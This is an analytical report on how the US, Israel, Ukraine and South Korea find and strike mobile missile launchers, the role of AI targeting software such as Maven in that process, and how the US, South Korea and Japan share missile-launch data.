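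Mobile launchers are hard to hit because there is so little time to strike them. A tunnel entrance doesn't move, so a pilot can bomb it at any hour without seeing the vehicle inside. The other side can respond by digging, however, and by April the two allies were also bombing bulldozers and other engineering equipment, presumably to slow that work.

*Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that in May, US intelligence assessed that Iran still had about 75 percent of its mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many of its underground missile sites were partly or fully working again. Digging out buried launchers cannot explain the rise from half in April to three-quarters in May, because the April figure already included them. Iran may have repaired damaged vehicles, or the two figures may differ because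 the May one covers only mobile launchers. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, disputed that the missile force had survived largely intact. It estimated that Iran had lost about half its launchers, but conceded that nobody knew how many of those were destroyed and how many were damaged or out of reach.

The same uncertainty applied to missiles. In late March US intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's arsenal, and thought that another third was probably damaged or buried, according to *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The allies had excellent conditions for counting, since Israel assessed that Iran had lost about 80 percent of its air defences, although crews kept firing small, simple anti-aircraft missiles that were hard to spot. Even so, after more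 than a month of flying over Iran, the two air forces could not determine whether a quarter or a half of the launchers were left.

### Ukraine, without control of the air

Ukraine has had to hunt launchers in Russia with drones and missiles because its aircraft cannot circle over Russian territory. In June 2025 it struck what it said were three launchers. One exploded, but the images were too poor to identify the vehicles for certain, according to Militarnyi's *General Staff*. The first loss that analysts verified came that August, when 14 drones hit a storage hangar in Russia's Kursk region. The drones destroyed at least one launcher for the Iskander, Russia's main short-range ballistic missile, and five reloading trucks, according to Army Recognition's *Ukrainian drones score first confirmed destruction of Russian Iskander-M missile system* (2025).

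Later strikes caught launchers at other points in the firing cycle. In March 2026 Ukrainian special forces said they had destroyed one in occupied Crimea while its crew was preparing an attack (RBC-Ukraine, *Russian Iskander systems destroyed by Ukraine's forces ahead of missile attack*, 2026). In May drones hit a launcher at a firing position near Taganrog, 145 kilometres from the front, while another drone filmed the strike, according to Militarnyi's *1st Center of Unmanned Systems of USF Destroyed an Iskander SRBM*. In October Ukraine's General Staff reported hitting a launcher at a reloading site near Fatezh, but The Kyiv Independent could not verify the claim (*Ukraine destroys Iskander-M missile launcher in Russia's Kursk Oblast, General Staff says*).

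The totals come from the Ukrainian government. On 11 October Defence Minister Yevhenii Khmara said that Ukraine had hit eight launchers since the start of September, destroying three and damaging five, and that the strikes had forced Russia to cancel or change planned attacks, according to h.ua's *Хмара* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Khmara has also given a total of 14 over a few months, but without independent confirmation, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Claims It Has Struck 14 Russian Missile Launchers*. At the end of November the ministry confirmed hits on several Iskanders and on S-400 air-defence systems (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine doubles hits on Russian missile launchers, ramping up mid-range strikes*).

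Russia's missile fire has not visibly decreased. Russia launched 36 ballistic missiles at Kyiv and the surrounding region overnight on 6–7 November, around the time Ukraine was hitting two launchers in Bryansk, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine strikes Russian missile launchers, air defense systems in Bryansk Oblast* (2026). On the night of 20 November, Ukraine struck three launchers and destroyed one, and Russia fired 27 ballistic missiles, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike 3 Russian ballistic missile launchers*. Russia might have fired more if Ukraine had not been hunting launchers, but there is no way to tell from the public figures.

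In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's hunt for Russia's ballistic missile launchers* (2026), former Ukrainian air force officer Anatolii Khrapchynskyi blamed a lack of weapons that can reach a launcher while it is exposed and a lack of real-time intelligence on its coordinates. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs 48 minutes to cover the 145 kilometres to the Taganrog site, so it can arrive in time only if it takes off long before the launcher appears or the launcher's crew stays put. Ukraine also wanted to steer its drones over Russia through the Starlink satellite network. President Volodymyr Zelensky said SpaceX refused because it feared escalation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine says it hit an Iskander launcher near the border*.

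Ukraine may have shortened the reach of Russian missiles into its territory by pushing the launchers back. *Ukraine Hunts Russian Missile Launchers*, from UNITED24 Media, an outlet with ties to the Ukrainian state, reports that Russia has moved them up to 200 kilometres from the border. Ukraine's military intelligence puts the basic Iskander's range at about 390 kilometres, so a crew firing from 200 kilometres back could reach at most about 190 kilometres into Ukraine.

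North Korean crews may now be part of this contest. In August 2026 a spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence said that North Korea was deploying a unit with six launchers and 120 ballistic missiles to Russia's Voronezh region. Russia had already received 40 of the missiles and had fired KN-23s at a Ukrainian village on 30 July, according to The Kyiv Independent's *North Korea deploying ballistic missile unit to Russia*. Neither ISW's account of the unit nor Ukraine's published claims identify a strike on it. Russia fired ballistic missiles from Voronezh during an attack on 30 October, but Ukraine's air force did not say whose crews launched them. ISW's analysts think North Korea could use Russian tactics to improve its own missile force. If so, its crews would be learning to fire while an enemy hunts them, which North Korea has had no other recent chance to practise.

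### What would be different in Korea

North Korea has far more mobile launchers than Iraq had in 1991, as The National Interest's *The Pentagon Learned the Hard Way That Scud Missile Hunting Wasn't Easy* points out, though US sensors and communications have improved a great deal since then. North Korea's terrain also makes launchers harder to find than in Iraq's fairly open desert, because crews can hide in wooded mountain valleys and ridges can block the radar of aircraft that stay south of the border.

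Like North Korea, Iran is mountainous and keeps launchers underground, so it is the closer comparison. But CSIS counts about as many underground facilities as launchers at Kal-gol in North Korea, so if the launchers are spread evenly, each blocked shelter would trap about one vehicle. Some of North Korea's missiles also travel by rail, and a railway tunnel usually has two ends to block.

Distance helped Israel in a way it would not help South Korea. Iran's missiles had to cross more than 1,000 kilometres, so each move away from its western border left fewer of them able to reach Israel. Russia also loses reach when it pulls its launchers back. But a KN-23 crew could retreat from the border and keep its targets in range. Short distances would help the allies in one way, because their jets would start minutes from the border instead of an hour or more away.

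North Korea's air defences also rely heavily on old Soviet designs, and the allies have stealth fighters. But Israel needed days before its aircraft could operate freely over western Iran, and its strikes on crews about to fire came three days into the war. A Kill Chain strike would have to succeed while North Korea's defences were still intact and no allied drones were circling overhead. Israel was in a roughly similar position on the morning of 13 June 2025. It struck first and by surprise, but Iran still fired more than 100 missiles within a day.

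## What does AI do between detection and the order to fire?

Between the first detection and the order to fire, AI picks possible launchers out of images, links reports about the same vehicle, suggests which target to strike first and with which weapon, and sends the request to someone who can approve it. In the systems that their makers and users have described publicly, people still confirm the target and give the order. The US military has used such software in war. South Korea has tried out weapon recommendations in an exercise, but in December 2026 the AI for its main command systems was still in development.

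Public accounts only partly explain what AI does between detection and the order to fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces how the US Army developed the Maven Smart System, now the US military's main AI targeting software, but leaves out the details of how it works because troops were using it in operations. *AI 기반 화력운용통제체계 발전방안 연구* (Kim, 2026), a master's thesis on AI fire control for the South Korean Army, lists the inputs and outputs more fully, but mostly describes what such a system should do. Kim found no case of the South Korean military using an AI fire-command system in real operations.

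### Spotting the launcher

Suppose the four-tube launcher from the earlier example has just left its tunnel, and a drone and a satellite have both passed over the valley. Detection software marks objects in their images that may be launchers. Maven does this with satellite pictures, drone video and synthetic aperture radar, which forms images through cloud and in darkness. An analyst then opens the marked images and decides what each object is.

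AI mostly saves search time, because the analyst opens a handful of pictures instead of scrolling through images of a whole valley. Army artillery staff gain more, according to Probasco, because they have no easy access to satellite images without Maven.

Software can sort radio and radar signals in a similar way, flagging the ones that match known equipment. In an exercise in October 2026, the South Korean Army flew both camera drones and drones that detect radio signals. The signal-detecting drones cannot find a launcher crew that keeps its radios off.

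False alarms are hard to avoid because launchers are rare and trucks are common. Suppose sensors record 10,000 vehicle-sized objects in a day, ten of them launchers, and the software recognises 90 percent of launchers but wrongly marks 1 percent of everything else. These rates are invented because the real ones are secret. The software would mark nine launchers and about 100 other objects, so about 1 in 12 marked images would show a launcher. At 30 seconds each, the 109 images would take nearly an hour to check. One analyst could manage that over a day, but not if most of the images arrived in the same ten minutes. A stricter setting would reduce false alarms but miss more launchers.

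Error rates rise when conditions change. Soldiers testing Maven noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. In Korea the software would have to work in snow and summer haze and detect vehicles under netting. Developers probably also have few field photographs of North Korea's newest launchers to train it on.

The South Korean Army wants software that automatically detects changes between images of the same place taken at different times. It would flag a vehicle that had appeared outside a tunnel since the previous day, even if it could not identify the type. Change detection is one part of a planned AI platform for satellite and map data, which would also support target identification and damage assessment. Dawn's *South Korean military to integrate satellite, geospatial data* (2026) reported in April that the Army had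 commissioned a research project to design the platform. An unnamed military official said that security, testing the technology and linking it to existing systems were still significant obstacles.

### One vehicle or two?

Fusion software uses the position, time and likely error of the drone's and the satellite's reports to estimate whether both are of the same vehicle. It produces a track, which is a record of one object's movements.

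Suppose the drone saw a large vehicle at 6:00 and the satellite saw one on the same road at 6:04. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 2.7 kilometres in four minutes. If the second sighting is two kilometres further along, the software can join the reports into one track. If it is five kilometres away, the software should start a new track. Without such software, staff have to compare coordinates from separate systems while the launcher keeps moving.

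Fusion also reduces false alarms. If a second sensor with the same error rates examines the 109 marked objects, about eight launchers and one other object will pass both checks. An object that passes both has an 89 percent chance of being a launcher, up from 8 percent after the first check. This gain depends on the sensors making independent mistakes, and a good decoy may fool both. If the same drone video reaches the system by two routes, the software may also count it as two sightings and overstate the chance that a vehicle is a launcher.

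The software can also wrongly join the launcher's track to that of a fuel truck that passed it on the road, sending the weapon to the truck. Kim wants such systems to display the source, time and reliability of the sensor data behind each result. An officer could then see when two seemingly independent reports came from the same drone.

South Korea's plans for Kill Chain include AI for identifying and tracking targets, according to *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026). The stated aims are faster decisions and fewer errors. These can conflict, because waiting for data from a second sensor reduces errors but delays the decision.

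### Ranking targets and choosing a weapon

Once an analyst accepts that the track is a launcher, the software can nominate it as a target and rank it against others. In Kim's outline, the software sets the order of attack by weighing each target's position and range, the threat it poses, its distance from friendly troops and the possible harm to civilians. This would help most if ten crews drove out at once, because the software could rescore all ten each time one moved, whereas a human team would have to work through them one by one.

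The quality of the ranking depends on how the score is designed. Suppose one launcher has just fired its first rocket and another is still driving to its firing position. A score based on threat alone would probably put the firing launcher on top. Yet the crew of a KN-25, a launcher for very large rockets, can fire successive rockets within 20 seconds, according to a CSIS analysis that Kim cites. A four-tube launcher would then be empty about a minute after its first shot, before almost any weapon could arrive, while the allies could still stop the launcher on the road.

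A single score can also hide uncertainty about what a target is. A vehicle with a 60 percent chance of being a launcher may rank above one with a 95 percent chance because it seems closer to firing, and an officer who sees only the ranking won't know that its identification is less certain. Staff can still move a target down the list or remove it, but time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, may keep them from doing so.

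Matching a weapon to the target is a better-defined problem. The software uses the range, ammunition, stocks and location of each unit to recommend a unit or assign one directly. Fire Weaver, an Israeli system made by Rafael, bases its choice on range, expected effect and distance to the nearest friendly unit, according to Kim.

The choice of weapon against a launcher would often depend on arrival time. Suppose staff expect the vehicle to stay where it is for six minutes. A ballistic missile fired from 300 kilometres away needs about five minutes to arrive, while a jet 120 kilometres away needs eight, so the software would recommend the missile. But if the crew drives off after four minutes, only the pilot still has a chance of hitting the vehicle. A commander who distrusts the six-minute estimate might reasonably choose the jet.

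Under the Kill Chain timetable that Hong reports, soldiers have three minutes to choose a weapon and decide whether to attack. Software could choose the weapon in seconds if its data were current. If a missile battery fired its last round two minutes ago and the record still shows it as loaded, a recommendation to use it is useless, and discovering the error takes up some of the time saved. Kim's thesis, completed in December 2025, describes South Korean fire control as passing targets up through layers of command by hand.

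The South Korean Army demonstrated a faster way in October 2026 at a training ground in Yangpyeong, east of Seoul. According to The Korea Times' *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*, drones sent live video to a command post, where AI software recommended weapons against a simulated enemy position. Officers reviewed the recommendation, the battalion commander made the final decision, and a 120-millimetre mortar fired.

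The exercise is the best public evidence that South Korean officers have used such software with live weapons, but it offers little evidence about strikes on launchers. A mortar reaches targets several kilometres away, while a launcher could be hundreds of kilometres north. The Korea Times gave no timings and mentioned no case of officers rejecting a recommendation. The Army flew 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types, and generally needs one operator for each drone. Its deputy chief for military innovation said South Korea already had many of the individual technologies, and the challenge was to make them work as one system.

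### Clearing the strike

Staff have to make sure that a missile won't cross an allied aircraft's path. Software can compare the missile's planned path with the positions and routes of aircraft, minute by minute, and suggest a short delay or a different weapon. It can only do this for aircraft in its database. If a South Korean missile unit can't see a US drone on its screen, a person has to call someone who can.

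South Korea's Joint Fire Operation System (JFOS-K), a command system that connects sensors with weapons across the whole theatre, should make such gaps less likely. Kadidal reports in *South Korea improves Joint Fire Operation System* that the country's arms procurement agency has upgraded it to cover the navy and air force as well as ground forces. The upgrade also linked it to a US system that manages targets and missions on a shared map. The agency described real-time connections and support for strike decisions, but did not mention AI or explain how the system clears airspace.

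To help assess the risk to civilians, software can check the target's position against a no-strike list and a map of buildings, and estimate how far the blast would reach. GIS Arta, the software that Ukraine uses to direct artillery, marks civilian facilities on its map so that staff don't have to look up each site. But a map will not show that villagers are sheltering in a warehouse, or that a bus has stopped behind the launcher. Someone has to look at the latest image and judge whether the expected harm is acceptable.

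### Getting the request to the commander

Maven sends each strike request from the analysts to the officers who choose targets, then to the firing unit, and then back to the analysts who check the damage. According to Probasco, staff without the software gather data, request permission and match munitions by hand, and can make mistakes at every stage. Maven keeps the image, coordinates and proposed weapon together, so nobody has to retype the coordinates.

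The software can put a request on a commander's screen within a second, but it can't shorten the time the commander needs to think or the time it takes to reach a president if the decision goes that high.

An allied strike has an extra delay because some of the information may be American and some of the weapons South Korean. Maven can limit what each user sees by role and security clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. The US commander in Korea, General Xavier Brunson, wants the allies to push ahead with a similar approach called attribute-based access control. The system checks a user's clearance, role and mission, then releases the data without anyone having to approve each transfer. A mistake in the rules could lock a South Korean officer out of the track he needs, or show him an American source he should not see.

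Brunson raised this in November 2026 at a meeting with General Jin Yong-sung, the chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff, who called for more advanced command systems powered by AI. The Korea Times article *Korea, US discuss facilitating joint all-domain operations at high-level military meeting* carries the account from Combined Forces Command (CFC), the US-South Korean headquarters that would lead both countries' forces in war. CFC announced no date or system. Brunson's call to "continue" suggests some of the work is under way, but the allies have not said how much targeting data already moves automatically.

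A network that connects everyone also gives North Korea something to attack. Choi warns that jamming could disrupt such networks and that striking one hub could paralyse a whole command system. Oh reports in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* that a Seoul National University professor argued at a defence ministry forum in September 2026 that military AI needs infrastructure suited to defence. Oh took this to include working on closed networks and with little bandwidth or computing power in wartime. Staff therefore still need to know how to pass a target by radio and paper map, which they may forget if every exercise runs on the software.

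### Checking the damage

After the strike, software can compare before-and-after images and mark what has changed. Maven stores the resulting assessments, so the officer who chose the target and the analyst who checks it use the same record. This speeds up the decision whether to strike again.

A burnt vehicle is fairly easy to recognise, but telling whether a launcher is intact inside a tunnel with a collapsed entrance is much harder, and US and Israeli analysts disagreed about this in Iran. Errors in this assessment also affect the earlier steps. If the software or an analyst records a damaged launcher as destroyed, it drops off the target list and sensors stop looking for it. If they record a destroyed decoy as a destroyed launcher, the allies think they have one fewer to find. Analysts therefore have to be able to enter "unknown", and the ranking has to treat that entry as a live target.

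### What Scarlet Dragon measured

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. The US government owns the resulting Maven Smart System, and the company Palantir develops it. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, refined the system in the Scarlet Dragon series of exercises. Soldiers practised finding, choosing and striking targets, first in simulation and later with live rounds, while developers updated the software about every 90 days.

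In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open at the corps' base in North Carolina. The system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which struck the tank. The "digital target pass," as Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, called it, took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. By August 2024 it took less than one minute, he told a conference attended by Military Times.

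Cogbill's figures show that the corps had almost removed the delay in passing a target from one computer system to another. They appear to cover only that step, and not the search beforehand, the commander's approval or the missile's flight. The first target was also as easy as possible, and Cogbill did not describe the later ones. A launcher in a Korean valley may be under trees, next to a decoy and about to leave.

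The other well-known figure compares staff numbers. According to Probasco, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. She doesn't say how performance was measured. The 2003 staff were fighting a real war against an enemy who moved and hid. The count of 20 also leaves out the engineers from at least 21 companies who contributed to the software. The saving in labour is probably large, but showing a hundredfold saving in a war would need better evidence.

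Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour. If 20 people split the targets equally and each worked alone, they would have 72 seconds per target. That is enough time to dismiss an obvious truck, but not much time to check a doubtful launcher with a second sensor.

Cogbill himself gave Maven a grade of C, according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. More recently, in the exercise Scarlet Dragon 26-1, soldiers loaded a mobile rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and deployed it while receiving target data through Maven, according to the US Department of War. The exercise was closer to what Korea would require because the weapon was moving, but the department's account gives no timings.

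### Maven at war

Maven's use spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. In August 2025 the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access, but only on a secret network. By the following March the Army was adding Maven to its training and education, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026). A licence that took effect on 1 October 2026 opened Maven to every Marine command, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

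That same month, Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026) reported on a letter in which the deputy defense secretary called Maven's integration essential. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was making Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the military's plans and budget.

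US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war, or about one every three minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said Maven had cut the time needed to analyse intelligence and select targets from days to seconds, according to *K메이븐 스마트 프로젝트의 과제*, a newspaper column by Park, a scholar at South Korea's National Defense University. Some reports say the US military also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to help analyse the data.

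These claims come from the people who ran the campaign and don't include the number of mobile launchers among the 2,000 targets. Many of the targets were probably buildings, radars and bases whose coordinates analysts had collected before the war. A fast system can work through such a list in days. Mobile launchers are harder to target, and in early April US intelligence assessed that about half of Iran's were still intact. Maven may have helped crews find the rest, but it did not make the launcher force easy to destroy.

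Officials and Palantir also describe Maven's role differently. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this one system could identify a target, propose a response and carry it out, according to SBS's *이란 상대로 한 미국의 AI 전쟁, 25년 전 시작됐다*. Palantir says that people always choose and approve the targets. Both statements can be true if Maven transmits an order that a person has approved. Neither shows how long that person looked at the target.

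### Is Maven in use in Korea?

Public sources do not appear to document any use of Maven in Korea by the end of 2026. Park writes about a future war, saying that the United States would immediately use Maven through its forces in Korea if North Korea attacked. SBS names Ukraine and several NATO members among the allies that use the system or plan to, but not South Korea.

*SFK Dragon Spotlight* (2025), from the US Seventh Air Force in Korea, describes American analysts who brought "traditional targeting processes" to that year's Ulchi Freedom Shield, the allies' summer exercise, and worked on cooperation with their South Korean partners. It does not mention Maven.

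The lack of documents doesn't prove that nobody in Korea uses Maven. Stanley said that Maven was in place across the department, and the new Marine licence covers all Marine commands, so some American staff in Korea can probably log in. It is unknown whether they have used Maven to plan strikes on North Korean launchers or shared its output with South Korean officers. In 2024 the Army expected Maven's first large exercise in the Pacific to be Yama Sakura in late 2026, which it holds with Japan. Japan reportedly decided in July 2026 to adopt the system.

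### South Korea's own systems

The upgraded JFOS-K is the clearest example of a South Korean system in service that connects sensors to weapons. The Army has also deployed an upgraded version of its main command system, the Army Tactical Command Information System. Choi describes AI as already integrated into that system but also, more cautiously, calls the upgrade groundwork for teams of soldiers and unmanned vehicles that use AI. Her account does not show the system recommending targets or weapons.

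Two other trials are less informative than the October exercise about a strike on land. *Defence Ministry to test out generative AI in South Korea-US military drill* (Jung, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the ministry planned to test its generative AI program, GeDAI, in that spring's exercise with US forces. The ministry had built GeDAI on public data, without classified documents, so the program was very unlikely to contain the launchers' locations.

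In May 2026 the arms company LIG D&A linked four unmanned boats to a simulator and ran mock battles against ships and submarines. The company says its software cut the time from detection to engagement to a tenth, according to Choi Ran (2026), in *무인기 수백 대, 누가 지휘하나⋯'AI 지휘통제'가 전쟁의 판 바꾼다*. This result is the company's own measurement, and a ship at sea is generally easier to track than a truck in a wooded valley.

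The most important project for an allied strike is the Allied Korea Joint Command and Control System (AKJCCS), which the two militaries have used since 2015 to command combined operations. Hanwha Systems won a 93.7 billion won contract in December 2025 to upgrade it. The new version is meant to analyse the situation with AI and offer automated decision support, so that operators have less data to work through. The South Korean military wants it operational by 2029.

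That date may be awkward because the allies aim to transfer wartime operational control, the authority to direct assigned forces in operations, to South Korea in 2028. If both schedules hold, a South Korean commander could spend the first months in charge using the old system. Rushing the upgrade would be worse, because staff would have to learn new software and new responsibilities at the same time.

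South Korea is also planning a separate system for its own forces, the next-generation joint command system (KCCS). It would cost about 300 billion won, connect the army, navy and air force networks in three phases, and use AI to analyse battlefield data and help plan operations. The procurement agency was still briefing companies about it on 29 September 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Hàn Quốc xây dựng hệ thống chỉ huy liên quân*. Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud are the preferred bidders for an AI platform that the ministry expects to build into KCCS.

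The defence ministry also plans to develop an "AI Staff Officer" by 2028, but the plan doesn't describe its duties. Kim uses the same term for software that recommends weapons and courses of action. The telecoms company SK Telecom showed a product called "AI staff" at an Army festival in October 2026, and Samsung SDS has proposed a "Korean TITAN", named after a US Army targeting system, according to 세계일보's *‘국방 AX’ 새 먹거리 부상… ICT 기업들 시장 공략 속도*. These are company proposals, and the similar name does not mean SK Telecom is building the ministry's AI Staff Officer.

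The Kill Web is still further from a finished system. An official presenting the idea in 2023 said it would make Kill Chain more effective rather than replace it, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's military to introduce 'Kill Web' concept*. Because officers could change the mission as it unfolds, the software would have to match weapon to target again whenever a jet turns back or the launcher moves. It would need live data from every unit involved, and JFOS-K, the AKJCCS upgrade and KCCS each supply part of that data.

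South Korea's 2026 budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving is 142.7 billion won, four times the previous year's. In *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표*, Yoo Seon-hee (2026) reported in December that the government also wants to control the data and models itself, and that security rules make it hard for the military to use foreign AI.

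Park sees a choice between connecting to Maven, which has been used in war, and building an independent system that would make South Korea less reliant on the United States. He thinks close links will be unavoidable after the transfer of operational control. Even with its own software, South Korea would have to exchange tracks and strike requests with US forces in seconds. Otherwise, both allies could fire at the same launcher and leave another nearby untouched.

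## How do the three governments share missile warnings?

Since 19 December 2023, the United States, South Korea and Japan have exchanged data on North Korean missile launches in real time. According to the official account, the data cover the launch point, flight path and expected landing point of missiles already in the air. They help the three countries warn people and aim interceptors, and they could show a pilot where to start looking for a launcher that has just fired. The official account describes no data that would help the allies hit a launcher before its first shot.

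### Why the data pass through the United States

South Korea and Japan are both treaty allies of the United States, but not of each other. Japan ruled Korea as a colony until 1945, and before 2014 the two had no agreement for sharing secrets about North Korea. A commentator who wanted closer ties complained in The Daily Signal's *U.S. Needs Asian Allies to Share North Korea Threat Information* that US officers had to switch off live feeds because of such limits on sharing.

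In December 2014 the three defence ministries agreed that South Korea and Japan could share classified information through the Pentagon. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement* (2014), the Pentagon marks South Korean information with an equivalent US classification and passes it to Japan, and does the same for Japanese information going to South Korea. The Pentagon already had security agreements with Seoul, from 1987, and with Tokyo, from 2007, so the two neighbours did not have to sign one with each other. The arrangement covers North Korea's nuclear and missile threats, and the information can include imagery and electronic intercepts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Korea, Japan, US Sign Trilateral Intel Sharing Agreement*. The arrangement isn't legally binding, and any of the three can leave by giving written notice.

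South Korea and Japan signed their own intelligence agreement, GSOMIA, in November 2016. Asia News Network's *Yoon says will ‘completely normalize’ military intelligence-sharing pact* describes it as legally binding. It allows the two countries to exchange secrets directly. In August 2019, after Tokyo restricted exports of semiconductor materials to South Korea in a dispute rooted in Japan's colonial rule of Korea, Seoul gave notice that it would end the agreement. Washington took this as an insult, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). Seoul suspended its decision that November, but experts thought the two countries made limited use of the agreement afterwards, according to Daily Sabah (2023). Seoul formally withdrew its two 2019 letters about the agreement on 21 March 2023 (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spokesperson's Press Briefing*, 2023).

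By June 2023, Washington ran one real-time warning system with Seoul and another with Tokyo. Japan and South Korea still shared information about a missile with each other only after it had landed, according to the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. That month the three defence ministers agreed to connect the two systems, TRT World's *US, South Korea, Japan to share North Korean missile warning data* (2023) reported.

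A month earlier, Yang Nak-gyu's *The Key to Korea-US-Japan Intelligence Exchange is 'Real-Time'* had described the likely route for the data. A South Korean missile-operations cell collects data from ground radars and from Aegis destroyers, warships that can track and engage ballistic missiles. A linked US cell in Korea adds data from satellites and reconnaissance aircraft. The data then go to the US command for the region, to US forces in Japan, and to Japan's forces, in that order. The ministry told Yang that it had not settled the details. Yang thought the ministry stressed the 2014 arrangement partly to avoid a dispute at home over joining the US missile-defence network.

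### From ignition to alert

The three countries first used the system on 14 January 2024, when North Korea fired a missile north-east from an inland site. Asia News Network's *Japan, US, South Korea swiftly shared radar information for first time* (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from government sources.

A US early-warning satellite detected the launch. These satellites carry infrared sensors that pick up a missile's hot exhaust within tens of seconds of ignition, according to Ankit Panda's *How Some U.S. Satellite Data Could Aid Japan and South Korea* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Neither South Korea nor Japan had early-warning satellites when he wrote.

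South Korean radar then tracked the missile as it climbed. The missile was still below the horizon of Japan's radars, so US forces passed the tracking data to Japan, whose crews found the missile sooner than they would have alone. Aegis crews have to track a missile for some time before they can fire an interceptor, so starting earlier improves their chances of stopping it. Japan sent its own data back to South Korea.

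The horizon explains why two radars on either side of a missile's path can follow more of the flight than one. The Earth curves away beneath a radar's beam, so a radar at sea level can detect a missile at distance d only if the missile is higher than about

h = d²/2R

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. At 200 kilometres the missile has to be about 3 kilometres up. At 800 kilometres it has to be about 50. (Radar waves bend slightly towards the ground, which lowers these figures a little, and mountains raise them.)

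A South Korean radar 200 kilometres from a launch would detect the missile almost at once, while a Japanese destroyer 800 kilometres from the launch would have to wait for it to climb or come closer. If the missile landed near the destroyer, the radar would lose it first and the destroyer could track it nearly to the water.

A second radar also makes the position more accurate while both are tracking, because radars measure distance much better than direction. If the measured direction is wrong by a tenth of a degree, the estimated position of a missile 500 kilometres away is off by nearly 900 metres to one side. Measuring the distance from a different angle corrects much of that error.

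### Estimating where it will land and where it came from

Once the motor has burned out, a missile mostly just falls, so software can calculate the impact point from one good measurement. If the missile is at height h, rising at speed w and moving forward at speed u, the time left before it hits flat ground is

t = (w + √(w² + 2gh))/g

and it travels another u × t before impact. At 40 kilometres up, rising at 1,000 metres per second and moving forward at 1,400, it has about 238 seconds and 333 kilometres to go. If the radar has the forward speed wrong by 1 percent, the estimate is off by more than 3 kilometres. The estimate improves as the missile gets closer, unless the missile manoeuvres, as a KN-23 can.

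The launch point is harder to estimate because the motor is still pushing the missile during the part of the flight that matters, so analysts need a model of how that type of missile climbs. Early detection limits the error a wrong model can cause. If the missile has climbed at 45 degrees or steeper, its horizontal distance from the launcher is no greater than its height, which is 3 kilometres when the nearby radar in the example detects it and 50 when the destroyer does. A satellite can do better if it detects the exhaust early, though a missile that reaches two kilometres per second in a minute has already travelled nearly 7 kilometres after 20 seconds, mostly upwards.

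Each government then compares the impact estimate with its own map and decides whether to tell people to take shelter. Panda thought US analysts could assess a launch within a minute or two of detecting it. A missile fired from 300 kilometres away lands after about five minutes, so people might get three minutes' notice. Early estimates are sometimes wrong, and Japan has issued mistaken alerts.

### Do they share anything seen before launch?

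South Korea's defence minister in 2023, Shin Won-sik, listed the launch site, flight path and impact point as shared data, according to Soo-hyang Choi's Reuters explainer, *US, Asian allies launch system to track North Korea missiles in real-time*. He said the sharing happens "when a missile takes off", as quoted in Daum's *South Korea, Japan, US sharing North Korean missile data* (2023). The *United States-Japan-Republic of Korea Trilateral Ministerial Joint Press Statement* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, also refers to missiles that North Korea has launched. Neither Shin's remarks in these reports nor the joint statement mentions launch preparations, such as vehicles leaving tunnels or crews raising missiles.

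*U.S. North Korea Intelligence Sharing Limited to Missiles... Effectively Blocked* (Kim Tae-hoon, 2026) reports, citing a South Korean military official, that the United States gives Seoul signs of a launch along with each missile's altitude, range and speed. The 2014 arrangement would also allow the Pentagon to pass one ally's photograph of a launcher to the other, but whether it does is not public. The closest hint comes from the South Korean news agency Newspim, which described the three countries' September 2026 exercise as covering every stage from spotting signs of a launch to interception. This suggests the three militaries at least have procedures for discussing such signs, but it doesn't show that the real-time link carries them.

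### Finding the launcher afterwards

The launch point is the most useful piece of shared data for an allied strike. Suppose staff receive it two minutes after the shot, accurate to 3 kilometres, and immediately fire a ballistic missile that takes five minutes to arrive. If the crew needs two minutes to pack up and then drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher is more than 3 kilometres away by the time the missile lands. The area that could contain it has grown from about 28 to about 125 square kilometres. A drone already overhead could search that area, but a missile aimed at the original coordinates would probably hit an empty road. In 1991, even aircrews who saw a Scud launch usually failed to find the vehicle.

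Launch points are still useful when crews fire repeatedly from the same place. If several missiles come from one valley, staff can bomb the nearby tunnel entrances or send a drone to the valley before the next shot.

The three-way exchange adds little to what South Korea already has for locating launchers. South Korean radars are the closest to the launchers, and Seoul already gets US satellite data through the older two-way link. Japan's radars usually detect a missile too late to help locate its launcher.

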